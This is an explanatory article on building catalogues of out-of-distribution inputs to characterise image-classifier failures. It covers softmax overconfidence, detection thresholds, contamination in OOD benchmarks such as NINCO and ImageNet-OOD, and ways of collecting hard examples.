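# Cataloguing out-of-distribution inputs to characterise classifier failures

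## What a catalogue of unusual inputs records

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers build one by fitting a model to labelled examples, called training data. In use, the classifier also receives inputs that differ from those examples. A photograph may show an object that is not on the list, a familiar object in fog, or nothing because the camera is broken. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and call inputs that match the training data in class and conditions in-distribution.

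A catalogue of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a curated collection in which each entry records an input, its origin, the kind of input it is, the response a classifier should give, and the response a particular classifier gave. Engineers and researchers compile catalogues to find where a classifier fails and to describe the failures in terms that somebody can act on.

### How a classifier arrives at a confident answer

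Most image classifiers are neural networks. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_c exp(o_c)

Here o_i is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0, so the probabilities are 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck.

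The formula cannot return "none of these", because the three probabilities add up to 1 whether the input is a cat, a teapot or a screen of static. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) describes a network with no class for boxing whose top answer for a boxing photograph was "volleyball", with a probability of 0.38. The same network assigned 7 out of 11 paintings to classes such as "ant" or "poncho" with a probability above 0.5.

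The exponential makes matters worse because a modest change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the probability of cat rises from 0.867 to 0.980. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to this as a source of unwarranted confidence. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But the network that found ants in paintings, which spreads its probabilities over 1,000 classes, gave noise an average top probability of only about 8%. It is hard to guess from an input's oddness whether a given network will answer confidently, so somebody has to test it.

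Developers can easily spot a confident mistake during testing because they have the correct label, but nobody has it once the classifier is in use. The downstream software typically receives a class name and acts on it, with no way to tell a wrong name from a right one. Hendrycks and Gimpel have medicine in mind when they say that classifiers "fail silently". A diagnostic model that should pass a hard case to a doctor may instead return a confident diagnosis, so the doctor never looks at the case. The output shown to users can also hide a classifier's uncertainty. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system* (2020), a report on a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, considers a lesion that scores 0.51 for benign and 0.49 for malignant. A user who sees only the higher-scoring class reads "benign" and doesn't learn that the scores were almost equal.

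### Shifts, artefacts and failure modes

The training distribution is the joint probability distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y that produced the training examples. For a classifier of food photographs, it is roughly the mixture of dishes, plates, kitchens and phone cameras that the pictures came from. Nobody can write this distribution down, and developers know it only through their sample.

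A semantic shift is a change in what the input shows that leaves none of the classifier's classes correct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier, whose classes are all dishes.

A covariate shift is a change in how a known class appears. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines it as a difference in P(X) between training and use, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The standard example, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The correct label for a car is still "car" in the dark.

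The two shifts are independent, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes. A picture of a bicycle at midnight therefore has both if bicycles are not on the list. A shift is a property of a whole distribution, but a catalogue entry is a single picture, so filing it under "covariate shift" means treating it as typical of such a change. Usage also varies, and *Safety Assurance* applies "semantic shift" more broadly than here, to any change over time in the distribution of labels.

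An artefact is a feature of an input that comes from recording, processing or generation rather than from the thing recorded. For instance, a scratched lens leaves the same line across every photograph. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists how the failure of each part of a vehicle camera affects the image: dead pixels, flare, bands of parallel lines, and an all-black or all-white image when the shutter malfunctions.

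A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a describable shared property, either of the inputs or of the mistake. For example, a classifier that has the label "bagel" but not "doughnut" has a failure mode if it repeatedly labels doughnuts as bagels, while a single such mistake is only an error. Ceccarelli and Secci use the term in its older engineering sense, for a way in which a component can break. The two senses are easy to confuse because a broken component, such as a stuck shutter, can cause a recurring classifier error but doesn't always.

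### Confidence scores and thresholds

The obvious remedy for silent failure is to look at the probability as well as the class. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of the class probabilities:

MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

The MSP for the cat photograph above is 0.867. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a baseline score, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven detection methods across many networks and found that most of the alternatives did not consistently beat the MSP.

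How far can one trust the score? On ordinary photographs it carries real information. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports confidence on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs: the median was 86.7% when the network was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. But the same paper's synthetic images, which people could not recognise as anything, reached a median of 88.1%. (The researchers optimised those images to score highly, so they show what is possible and not what a camera is likely to deliver.)

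Hendrycks and Gimpel think a classifier's confidence is misleading in isolation but useful for comparing inputs. They gave photographs of scenes to a classifier with ten unrelated classes, and its average confidence was 72%. But it was more confident on a random in-distribution image than on a random scene 95% of the time. This difference can also nearly disappear. For a grammar tagger that they trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts, the corresponding figure was 61%, while chance would give 50%.

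An engineer turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. The system accepts an input as in-distribution if its score is at or above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. The score and threshold together make an OOD detector. After rejecting an input, the system can ask a person, steer the machine into a safe state, or give no answer. Researchers conventionally set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. For two ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues use as examples, that threshold was an MSP of 38%.

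The table shows an invented test with 200 in-distribution and 50 OOD images, at that threshold and at a stricter one.

| | Accepted at 0.38 | Rejected at 0.38 | Accepted at 0.60 | Rejected at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in-distribution images | 190 | 10 | 170 | 30 |
| 50 OOD images | 20 | 30 | 12 | 38 |

At the lower threshold, the detector accepts 190 of the 200 in-distribution inputs, a true positive rate of 95%. It also wrongly accepts 20 of the 50 OOD inputs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 reduces the FPR to 24% (12/50), but it also reduces the true positive rate to 85%, so the detector rejects three times as many in-distribution inputs (30 instead of 10).

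"Positive" means in-distribution here, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution input that the system accepts, not a false alert. The true positive rate ignores whether the predicted label is correct, so a cat that the system accepts and calls a dog counts as a true positive.

The FPR depends heavily on which OOD inputs are tested. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and checked that each photograph shows nothing from the 1,000 commonly used ImageNet classes. With the MSP as the score, one strong network had an average FPR of 52% over the 64 classes. The FPR was 7% for gramophones, 81% for doughnuts, and 100% for Galápagos fur seals, which look much like sea lions, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

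### The fields of an entry

Suppose a delivery van has a camera and a classifier with four classes: motorway, town street, car park and tunnel. One morning the shutter sticks and the camera sends an all-black frame. The classifier outputs "tunnel" with a score of 0.93, far above the threshold, and the van switches on its headlights in a sunny street. Nobody notices until the workshop finds the fault. The catalogue entry might look like this.

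| Field | What it holds | The black frame |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The file exactly as the classifier received it | One frame, every pixel at zero |
| Source | Where the input came from and how it was found | Van's front camera, in normal use; workshop confirmed a stuck shutter |
| Expected response | A stated label, or declining to give one | Decline |
| Category labels | The kind of shift or artefact, and anything finer | Artefact; brightness; no visible content |
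| Annotators' votes | Each person's answer, kept separately | Decline, decline, "tunnel", decline, decline |
| Classifier version | The exact model that ran | Scene classifier 3.2 |
| Output | The class it gave | "Tunnel" |
| Confidence | The MSP | 0.93 |

The case is invented, and a real classifier might well do better on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black images. On the three networks they single out, the MSP detector rejected every black image. ViM and Mahalanobis distance, which use the network's internal features, accepted all of them on two of those networks. So black frames get past some detectors, including ones that do well on natural photographs.

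The expected response needs its own field because the same fault can call for different responses. A half-stuck shutter gives a dim frame in which the street is still visible, so the classifier should answer "town street". The fully black frame comes from the same fault but has no right label. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes robustness, where the system should still give the correct label, from detection, where it should raise a flag. The paper also describes an awkward case, a picture of a knife and a hat. A system that screens for dangerous objects and may give only one label could answer "hat", which is correct for part of the picture, and pass the knife as safe.

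Their results also support labelling each entry by category. They measured how often a single network gave an ordinary image a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than an unusual one. The figure was 91% for images of new classes, 79% for corrupted images, 65% for synthetic images and 58% for images that an attacker had altered. An average over unlabelled entries would mostly reflect how many of each kind the curator happened to collect.

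One annotator in the example voted "tunnel", which is understandable because an unlit tunnel could produce much the same frame. When Bitterwolf and colleagues could not tell whether a photograph contained an ImageNet object, they excluded the photograph, which suits a benchmark that needs unambiguous answers. In a catalogue, the disagreement is worth recording because a classifier may well fail on inputs that people disagree about.

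The last three fields describe a run of one classifier and change with the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. One network labelled it "orange" with confidence above the threshold, and an older one labelled it "squirrel monkey" with confidence below the threshold. A record of either label would be of little use without the network's name.

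### Test sets and lists of failures

An ordinary test set is a sample, ideally random, of the inputs a classifier is meant to handle, and it is used to estimate average accuracy. If the van's classifier gets 9,700 of 10,000 random frames right, its accuracy on such frames is about 97%. A catalogue cannot provide this estimate because its curators chose the entries for being unusual, as with ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of familiar classes. A classifier that fails on 70% of a catalogue may fail very rarely on the road. However, a random test set can easily miss rare inputs. If the shutter sticks and produces a black frame once in a million frames, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no black frame.

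People also use the word "catalogue" for a list of failure types. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, use it for their list of eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure. One of the six is "common corruption", with a short definition covering tilted, zoomed or noisy images. The list gives engineers and lawyers a shared vocabulary, as intended, but its definitions can't serve as test inputs for a classifier. Ceccarelli and Secci went further by writing software that produces the damaged image for each camera fault, then running six object detectors on the results.

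### What a catalogue is for

The first use of a catalogue is to find failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues used black, white and grey images, which are about as simple as inputs get, and found faults in detectors that had seemed excellent when tested on photographs of animals and food.

The second is describing failures. The category labels let people say what a group of errors has in common, and so identify it as a failure mode. ImageNet-X, for example, labels ImageNet photographs for factors such as pose and lighting. A developer can work out what to collect next from knowing that a classifier calls doughnuts bagels, but not from an FPR of 52%.

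The third is comparing classifiers on the same entries. On NINCO, again with the MSP, the network with the average FPR of 52% does slightly worse overall than a second network, which averages 47%, but the differences within categories can be much larger and go in either direction. The second network wrongly accepts 34% of the pictures of walking frames, against 78% for the first, which would matter to a hospital choosing between them. It also wrongly accepts 67% of the pictures of French fries, against 38% for the first.

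## Deciding which inputs fall outside the classifier's task

A written rule should determine the expected response in each catalogue entry. Without one, some annotators will decline to label a snow-covered street because it looks unlike the training frames, while others will label it "town street", and nobody can say which response the classifier should have given. The rule depends on what "out-of-distribution" means, and researchers use the term in at least three different ways.

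### Three definitions of out-of-distribution

Bitterwolf and colleagues call an input OOD if it shows none of the classifier's classes, not even in the background. This definition covers only semantic shift, so a familiar object in fog is still in-distribution. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call the task of finding such OOD inputs "new-class detection" in *ImageNet-OOD*.

A more literal definition counts an input as OOD if it comes from a different source than the training data, whatever it shows. Almost anything qualifies, so researchers test a detector on a stand-in, usually another public dataset. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues call the usual pairings, such as handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, "relatively arbitrary" and warn that success on them may not carry over to real use.

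Under another definition, an input is in-distribution if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD otherwise. Yang and colleagues call detecting OOD inputs in this sense "failure detection". An input from a new class is always OOD under this definition, since every available label is wrong, but so is an ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels.

The delivery van's classifier has four classes: motorway, town street, car park and tunnel. Suppose all its training frames came from one model of camera in summer.

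| Frame | Classifier's answer | OOD if no known class is present? | OOD if the source differs? | OOD if the answer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street in snow, new camera | "Town street" | No | Yes | No |
| The same frame, after a software update | "Car park" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Farmyard in summer, old camera | "Car park" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motorway in summer, old camera | "Town street" | No | No | Yes |

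The definitions treat the snowy street differently because they serve different purposes. A developer looking for classes to add doesn't need the frame, since "town street" is already on the list. A fleet manager who wants early warning that conditions have changed wants to see it even while the classifier still gets it right. A safety engineer wants to stop wrong answers from reaching the headlights, so the frame matters to them only after the update.

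The best test for the expected response is whether the input contains a known class. If the test were whether the classifier's answer is wrong, the expected response would change with every software version, and the catalogue's entries would be defined by the errors they are supposed to explain. If the test were the input's source, the classifier would have to decline a street it can recognise. The source and the error are still worth recording, and each entry already has fields for them. The source and category labels record the new camera and the snow, and the output records the mistake.

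### Writing the rule

A rule for the van might have four lines:

1. If the frame shows none of the four scenes, the classifier should decline.
2. If it shows one of them, the classifier should give that label, whatever the weather, camera or picture quality.
3. If it shows more than one, the classifier should give the label for the place where the van is.
4. If annotators cannot tell which scene it is, the classifier should decline, and the entry should keep their votes.

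Most of the work in deciding which inputs fall outside the task is defining the classes. For example, someone has to decide whether the car deck of a ferry counts as a car park. Either answer is acceptable, as long as they decide before looking at the classifier's output. If they decide afterwards, they will be tempted to choose whichever answer makes the classifier right.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had to settle such questions for the 1,000 commonly used ImageNet classes. Each class has a list of keywords meant to be synonyms, but they often differ slightly in meaning. The list for orangutans includes "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species, so a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits the first keyword but not the second. They counted an image as OOD only if it fits no keyword, so the Sumatran orangutan is not OOD. A northern elephant seal is OOD because the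 nearest class is "sea lion", and sea lions have external ears, which elephant seals lack. They based these decisions on dictionary definitions and, in hard cases, on sources such as Wikipedia.

How literally to read a label is a separate problem. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle", and which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat then belongs to a new class if "dog" means dog, but is an unusual example of a known class if "dog" stands for animals. Nothing in the network determines which reading is correct, so the rule has to state what the classifier's users need the label to mean.

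The line about several scenes also depends on how the classifier is used. For an image with a dog next to a cat, Guille-Escuret and colleagues regard either single label as wrong and want the system to raise a flag. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, the same image is in-distribution because it contains a known class, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake. The van can avoid this conflict because it is only ever in one place. The screening system can't avoid it when a knife and a hat appear together, and might have to give the label of the more dangerous object.

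### Known classes in supposedly unknown images

Many published OOD test sets include images of objects from the classifier's own classes, although their users assume they don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly used as OOD data for ImageNet classifiers, and looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded unclear images from the count. The table gives six of their results.

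| Test set | Contents | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of surroundings | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species of living things | 57.0% |
| Textures | Objects showing one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images from the larger ImageNet collection, outside the 1,000 classes | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
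| iNaturalist plants | 110 species of plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the top two rows and about 2 for the bottom two, so sampling error cannot explain the differences.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class in the OOD set is the same as a known class or part of one. Places has a class "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". ImageNet-O has pickles, although "cucumber" is an ImageNet class. In incidental contamination, individual photographs happen to contain an object from a known class. Photographs of table knives, which belong to no known class, often include a plate, which is a known class. Pictures labelled "striped" often show a zebra.

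Comparing two lists of class names is enough to remove categorical contamination, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at the images. In the Textures dataset, for example, earlier researchers removed four patterns whose names matched known classes, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but the contaminated share fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

### Why contamination penalises better detectors

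When a detector correctly accepts a contaminated image, the test counts a false positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a desert road, empty except for a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer (ViT), one of the stronger networks in their study, recognises the pole with a confidence above the threshold, which the test records as an error. ResNet-50, an older network, recognises nothing in the picture, so its confidence stays low and the test counts the image as a correctly rejected OOD input.

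A short formula shows the size of the effect. Let c be the contaminated share of the test set, a the acceptance rate on the contaminated images, and f the true false positive rate, which is the acceptance rate on the images that really are OOD. Then

measured FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose that 57% of an OOD test set is actually in-distribution, as in Species. A detector that accepts 95% of those images and rejects every true OOD image has a true FPR of zero, but its measured FPR is 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0 ≈ 54%. A worse detector accepts only 50% of the in-distribution images and wrongly accepts 20% of the true OOD images. Its measured FPR is 0.57 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.20 ≈ 37%, which is 17 percentage points lower than the first detector's.

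Solving the formula for f to correct old results requires a, which nobody knows without looking at the pictures to identify the contaminated ones. The value of a need not be 95%, because many of the known objects are small, half-hidden or in the background.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images from their samples and rerunning the test. On Species, the ViT's FPR fell by about 26 percentage points with the MSP as the score and by about 33 points with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest known class. Contamination had therefore hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage over the MSP. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species contained a known object, so most of these apparent failures were correct answers.

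### How NINCO keeps known classes out

In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They started with candidate classes from existing collections and newly gathered photographs, and dealt with categorical contamination by checking each class against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. More than half of the final classes (35 of 64) come from Species, so a badly contaminated set can still supply good material.

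They then inspected every image in the surviving classes themselves. Nobody can remember 1,000 class names, so the screen showed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each picture. They removed a picture if any part of a known object was visible or they could not decide. They also removed pictures that didn't show the intended subject, such as the animal tracks and remains that are common on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. This left 5,879 images.

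Bitterwolf and colleagues think software could not do the inspection, because the filter would have to be a detector that already solved the problem the test set is meant to pose. However, their own method relies slightly on a network. If the ViT missed a small object, its five suggestions would not have prompted the inspectors to look for it, and they may have missed it too.

The class structure is as useful as the cleaning. The table gives the FPR on some NINCO classes for the ViT and a ConvNeXt, both using Mahalanobis distance as the score.

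| NINCO class | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | 87% |
| Doughnuts | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | 83% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 8% | 92% |
| Gramophone | 0% | 88% |
| Average over all 64 classes | 27.5% | 49.6% |

The ViT has the lowest average of any combination in the study, but it still accepts five in six pictures of doughnuts. The networks often take doughnuts for bagels, quesadillas for burritos, and cat-faced spiders for barn spiders. A person would have little trouble telling a doughnut from a bagel. Fur seals, which the networks take for sea lions, are harder, and it may be unfair to expect a classifier to decline them. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this with a ViT trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has a class for fur seals. It labelled 92% of the pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion",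 so the pictures contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

The errors on gramophones appear to have a different cause. The same ConvNeXt accepts none of them when the MSP is the score, because its class probabilities are low enough to reject them. Switching to Mahalanobis distance introduces the error. A developer who saw only the averages would miss this, because the ConvNeXt's averages are similar, at 47.2% with the MSP and 49.6% with Mahalanobis distance.

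These percentages are imprecise because the classes are small, ranging from 31 images for a kind of clam to 176 for a kind of salamander. A single clam image changes that class's FPR by more than 3 percentage points. Even with 100 images of doughnuts, an FPR of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the table is weak evidence that the ConvNeXt handles doughnuts better than the ViT. The gap for silverfish, 8% against 92%, is far too large to be due to chance.

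The average over the 64 classes, like the error rate on any catalogue, does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample of all the inputs a classifier might receive. They recommend publishing the result for each class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

### Separating new classes from new appearances

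Even with known objects removed, a test may not isolate the response to new classes, because photographs of new classes often come from a different source and so look different as well. A detector that rejects them may be reacting to the unfamiliar object or to the unfamiliar style. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore sort inputs by both class and appearance. "Shifted" images look different from the training images but belong to a known class, while "Far OoD" images look different and belong to a new class. "Near OoD" images look like the training images but belong to a new class, so only they test the response to a new class on its own.

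To collect real photographs of this kind, Yang and colleagues used the larger ImageNet collection, whose makers assembled it in the same way as the 1,000 familiar classes. The class names come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The team removed the 1,000 classes, everything above them in the tree (such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream) and everything below them.

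They also removed every living thing, because the tree is unreliable for living things. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but does not sit above "cattle" in the tree. This left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each of them with each known class would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons, so they compared only candidates and known classes that share a direct parent, which took 13,831 comparisons. They rejected pairs that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violins and violas. The final set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

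The two sets have different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues object that NINCO is small and draws on outside sources, so detectors may exploit differences in style. ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants, so it could not have revealed the problem with fur seals. Its images were also inspected less closely than NINCO's. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes and 6 hours on a final review of the 31,807 images for mislabelling. The review averaged about 0.7 seconds per image, so some incidental contamination probably remains.

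### Detectors that seemed to improve

Yang and colleagues used the set to test whether newer scores detect new classes better than the MSP does. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over 13 networks.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Wrong answers, ImageNet-OOD |
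|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, ASH-B beats the MSP by 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B does slightly worse than the MSP, and no score beats the MSP by as much as 1 point. The two sets also contain different objects, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that style was responsible, but Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence.

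In one test, when an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. ViM scored the original photograph above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images but the zoomed version above only 62% of them, although the class had not changed. MSP still scored the zoomed version above 95% of them.

Another test used untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a score computed from it should not separate one set of images from another. On ImageNet-OOD, the scores did about as well as guessing, as expected. But they tended to mark blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as in-distribution. The scores therefore partly measure a property of the image that is unrelated to anything a classifier has learned.

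Because of this sensitivity, detectors also reject images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the MSP rejected 18% and ViM rejected 22%. For drawings, toys and other renditions of known classes, the rates were 42% and 69%. A van using ViM might well reject an image of the snowy street that its classifier had labelled correctly.

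The last column of the table changes the definition of OOD from "new class" to "wrong answer", and the ranking changes with it. Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit itself as the score, beats the MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes and loses to it by 2.8 points at detecting wrong answers. This looks odd, because images of new classes count as OOD under both definitions. The explanation lies in the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues split the AUROC for new classes accordingly:

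AUROC = A × AUROC(correct) + (1 − A) × AUROC(incorrect)

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on in-distribution images, and the two terms compare new-class images with the correctly and the incorrectly classified ones. Replacing the MSP with Max-Logit slightly lowers the AUROC for correctly classified images, from 86.9% to 86.3%, but raises it for incorrectly classified images from 54.7% to 61.8%. If A is 78%, the overall AUROC rises from 79.8% to 80.9%. Max-Logit is therefore no better at separating new classes from correctly classified images, and the overall gain comes from giving higher scores to misclassified ones. This helps somebody who is collecting new classes but makes it harder to catch the classifier's errors.

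### The case for detecting every kind of shift

Guille-Escuret and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from detectors' sensitivity to appearance. Any kind of unusual input can do harm in use, so they want detectors that flag every kind, a goal they call broad OOD detection. Their benchmark, BROAD, has twelve datasets covering five kinds of input: new classes, corrupted images, synthetic images, images altered by an attacker, and images with two known classes.

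They defend flagging familiar objects in bad conditions against the objection that a classifier ought to classify them correctly. They argue that correct classification is often harder than flagging. A detector can also run alongside an existing classifier without affecting its accuracy, while training a classifier to handle distribution shifts may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. And some users need the flag regardless of the classifier's answer, for instance to tell a generated image from a genuine photograph.

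Current scores fall well short of this goal. On a ViT, ViM reached an AUROC of 96% for new classes but only 57% for images that an attacker had altered. A version of Mahalanobis distance that averages over all the network's layers reached 96% for corrupted images but only 26% for images containing two known classes. A result so far below 50% means that it usually ranked the two-class images as more normal than ordinary ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also combined several scores by modelling which combinations of values are usual for correctly classified images. This method averaged 84% over the five kinds of input, compared with 78% for the best single score.

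For corrupted and attacked images, they ran the test in two versions. In the first, the detector had to flag every altered image, and in the second, only those that the classifier got wrong. They found that the same scores tended to do well in both, and suggest that designers may not have to choose between the two goals. They did not run the second version on new classes, where no answer can be correct, so this finding does not cover the reversal on ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues traced to ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Even where the rankings agree, the two goals differ for a user, because a detector that flags every snowy street can rank first in both tests and still flag many images that the classifier labels correctly.

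A catalogue can include all five kinds of input without adopting the broad definition. The correct response to the snowy street is still "town street", and the category label "snow" lets the fleet manager check separately whether a detector noticed the change.

BROAD also has some of the contamination described above. Its new-class images come from iNaturalist plants, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known class in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they checked.

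ImageNet-O has remained in use alongside the cleaner sets. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose a score based on the gap between the largest logit and the ones that follow it. They test it on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O, and describe the classes in all three as disjoint from the training classes, but the pickles show that this isn't true of ImageNet-O. One paper can't establish what the whole field does, but it does show that a test set can stay in use for years after an audit has found it flawed. Researchers who need to compare their results with older ones can use the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues published from eleven earlier test sets. These contain 2,715 images in total, or about 250 per set, which is enough to reveal a large error in a published FPR but not to rank two detectors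 with similar results.

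## Collecting difficult inputs from real sources

Unusual inputs are hard to find because they are rare. Curators can search for them by keyword, run a classifier over a large pool and keep what it gets wrong, pay people to hunt for errors, or collect complaints from users. These methods differ in cost and in the failures they tend to miss. Measuring how often a failure happens in use requires a random sample, which none of these methods provides.

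### Searching by keyword

The simplest method is to search for images using words that describe the oddity. A 2014 collection of abnormal objects came from Google and Yahoo image searches that combined "abnormal", "strange", "weird" and "unusual" with class names such as "car". Duplicates, irrelevant results and poor pictures were removed. Because good examples were scarce, the collection includes only the six classes for which at least 100 images could be found (aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas), with 617 images in all.

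The results of a keyword search depend on what people photograph and how they caption it. The searches for this collection returned many cars, chairs and sofas shaped like other objects, such as a car shaped like a shoe, but few such aeroplanes, because hardly anybody can remodel an aeroplane. A search for "abnormal people" mostly returned unusual faces. Keyword search is therefore good at finding things that people consider strange. It tends to miss things that look ordinary to people but confuse a classifier, such as a doughnut that the classifier mistakes for a bagel, because people have no reason to caption them as strange.

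More specific search queries find a wider range of images. For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) searched Google and the photo-sharing site Flickr with terms for countries, materials, decades and odd versions of an object, such as "odd helmet". Borji also browsed the search engine's groupings, such as "clay", "neon" and "sketch". D2O has 8,060 images in 36 categories, and three annotators checked every label. Some of the images come from generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, so a curator who wants only genuine photographs has to filter them out.

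Ten networks trained on ImageNet labelled about 30% of the D2O images correctly on average, and the best network labelled about 60% correctly. They did worst on kites, which they often mistook for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas. Borji included easy images as well as hard ones so that D2O would reflect average rather than worst-case performance. But Borji also favoured odd items while collecting, so the 60% figure depends on one curator's choices, and another curator using the same search engines could have got a quite different result. D2O's main advantage is that Borji did not use a classifier's mistakes to choose the images, so they were not selected to fool any one network.

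### Keeping what a classifier gets wrong

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the candidate inputs that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A from real photographs of familiar classes.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" uses 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The researchers then downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on user-supplied labels and tags.

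Two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet filtered the photographs. The team trained one further on the 200 classes and ignored the other's 800 unneeded logits. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The team kept a photograph only if both networks misclassified every crop and neither gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

Some errors, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others. The team wanted a variety of errors, so they made a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked clear photographs from the shortlist that show only one known class.

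| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Survived the two networks | 8,925 |
| On the shortlist, with each confusion capped at 15 | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more images with more time. The ratio of 80 to 81,413 therefore reflects how long the students worked and does not measure how often networks fail on dragonflies.

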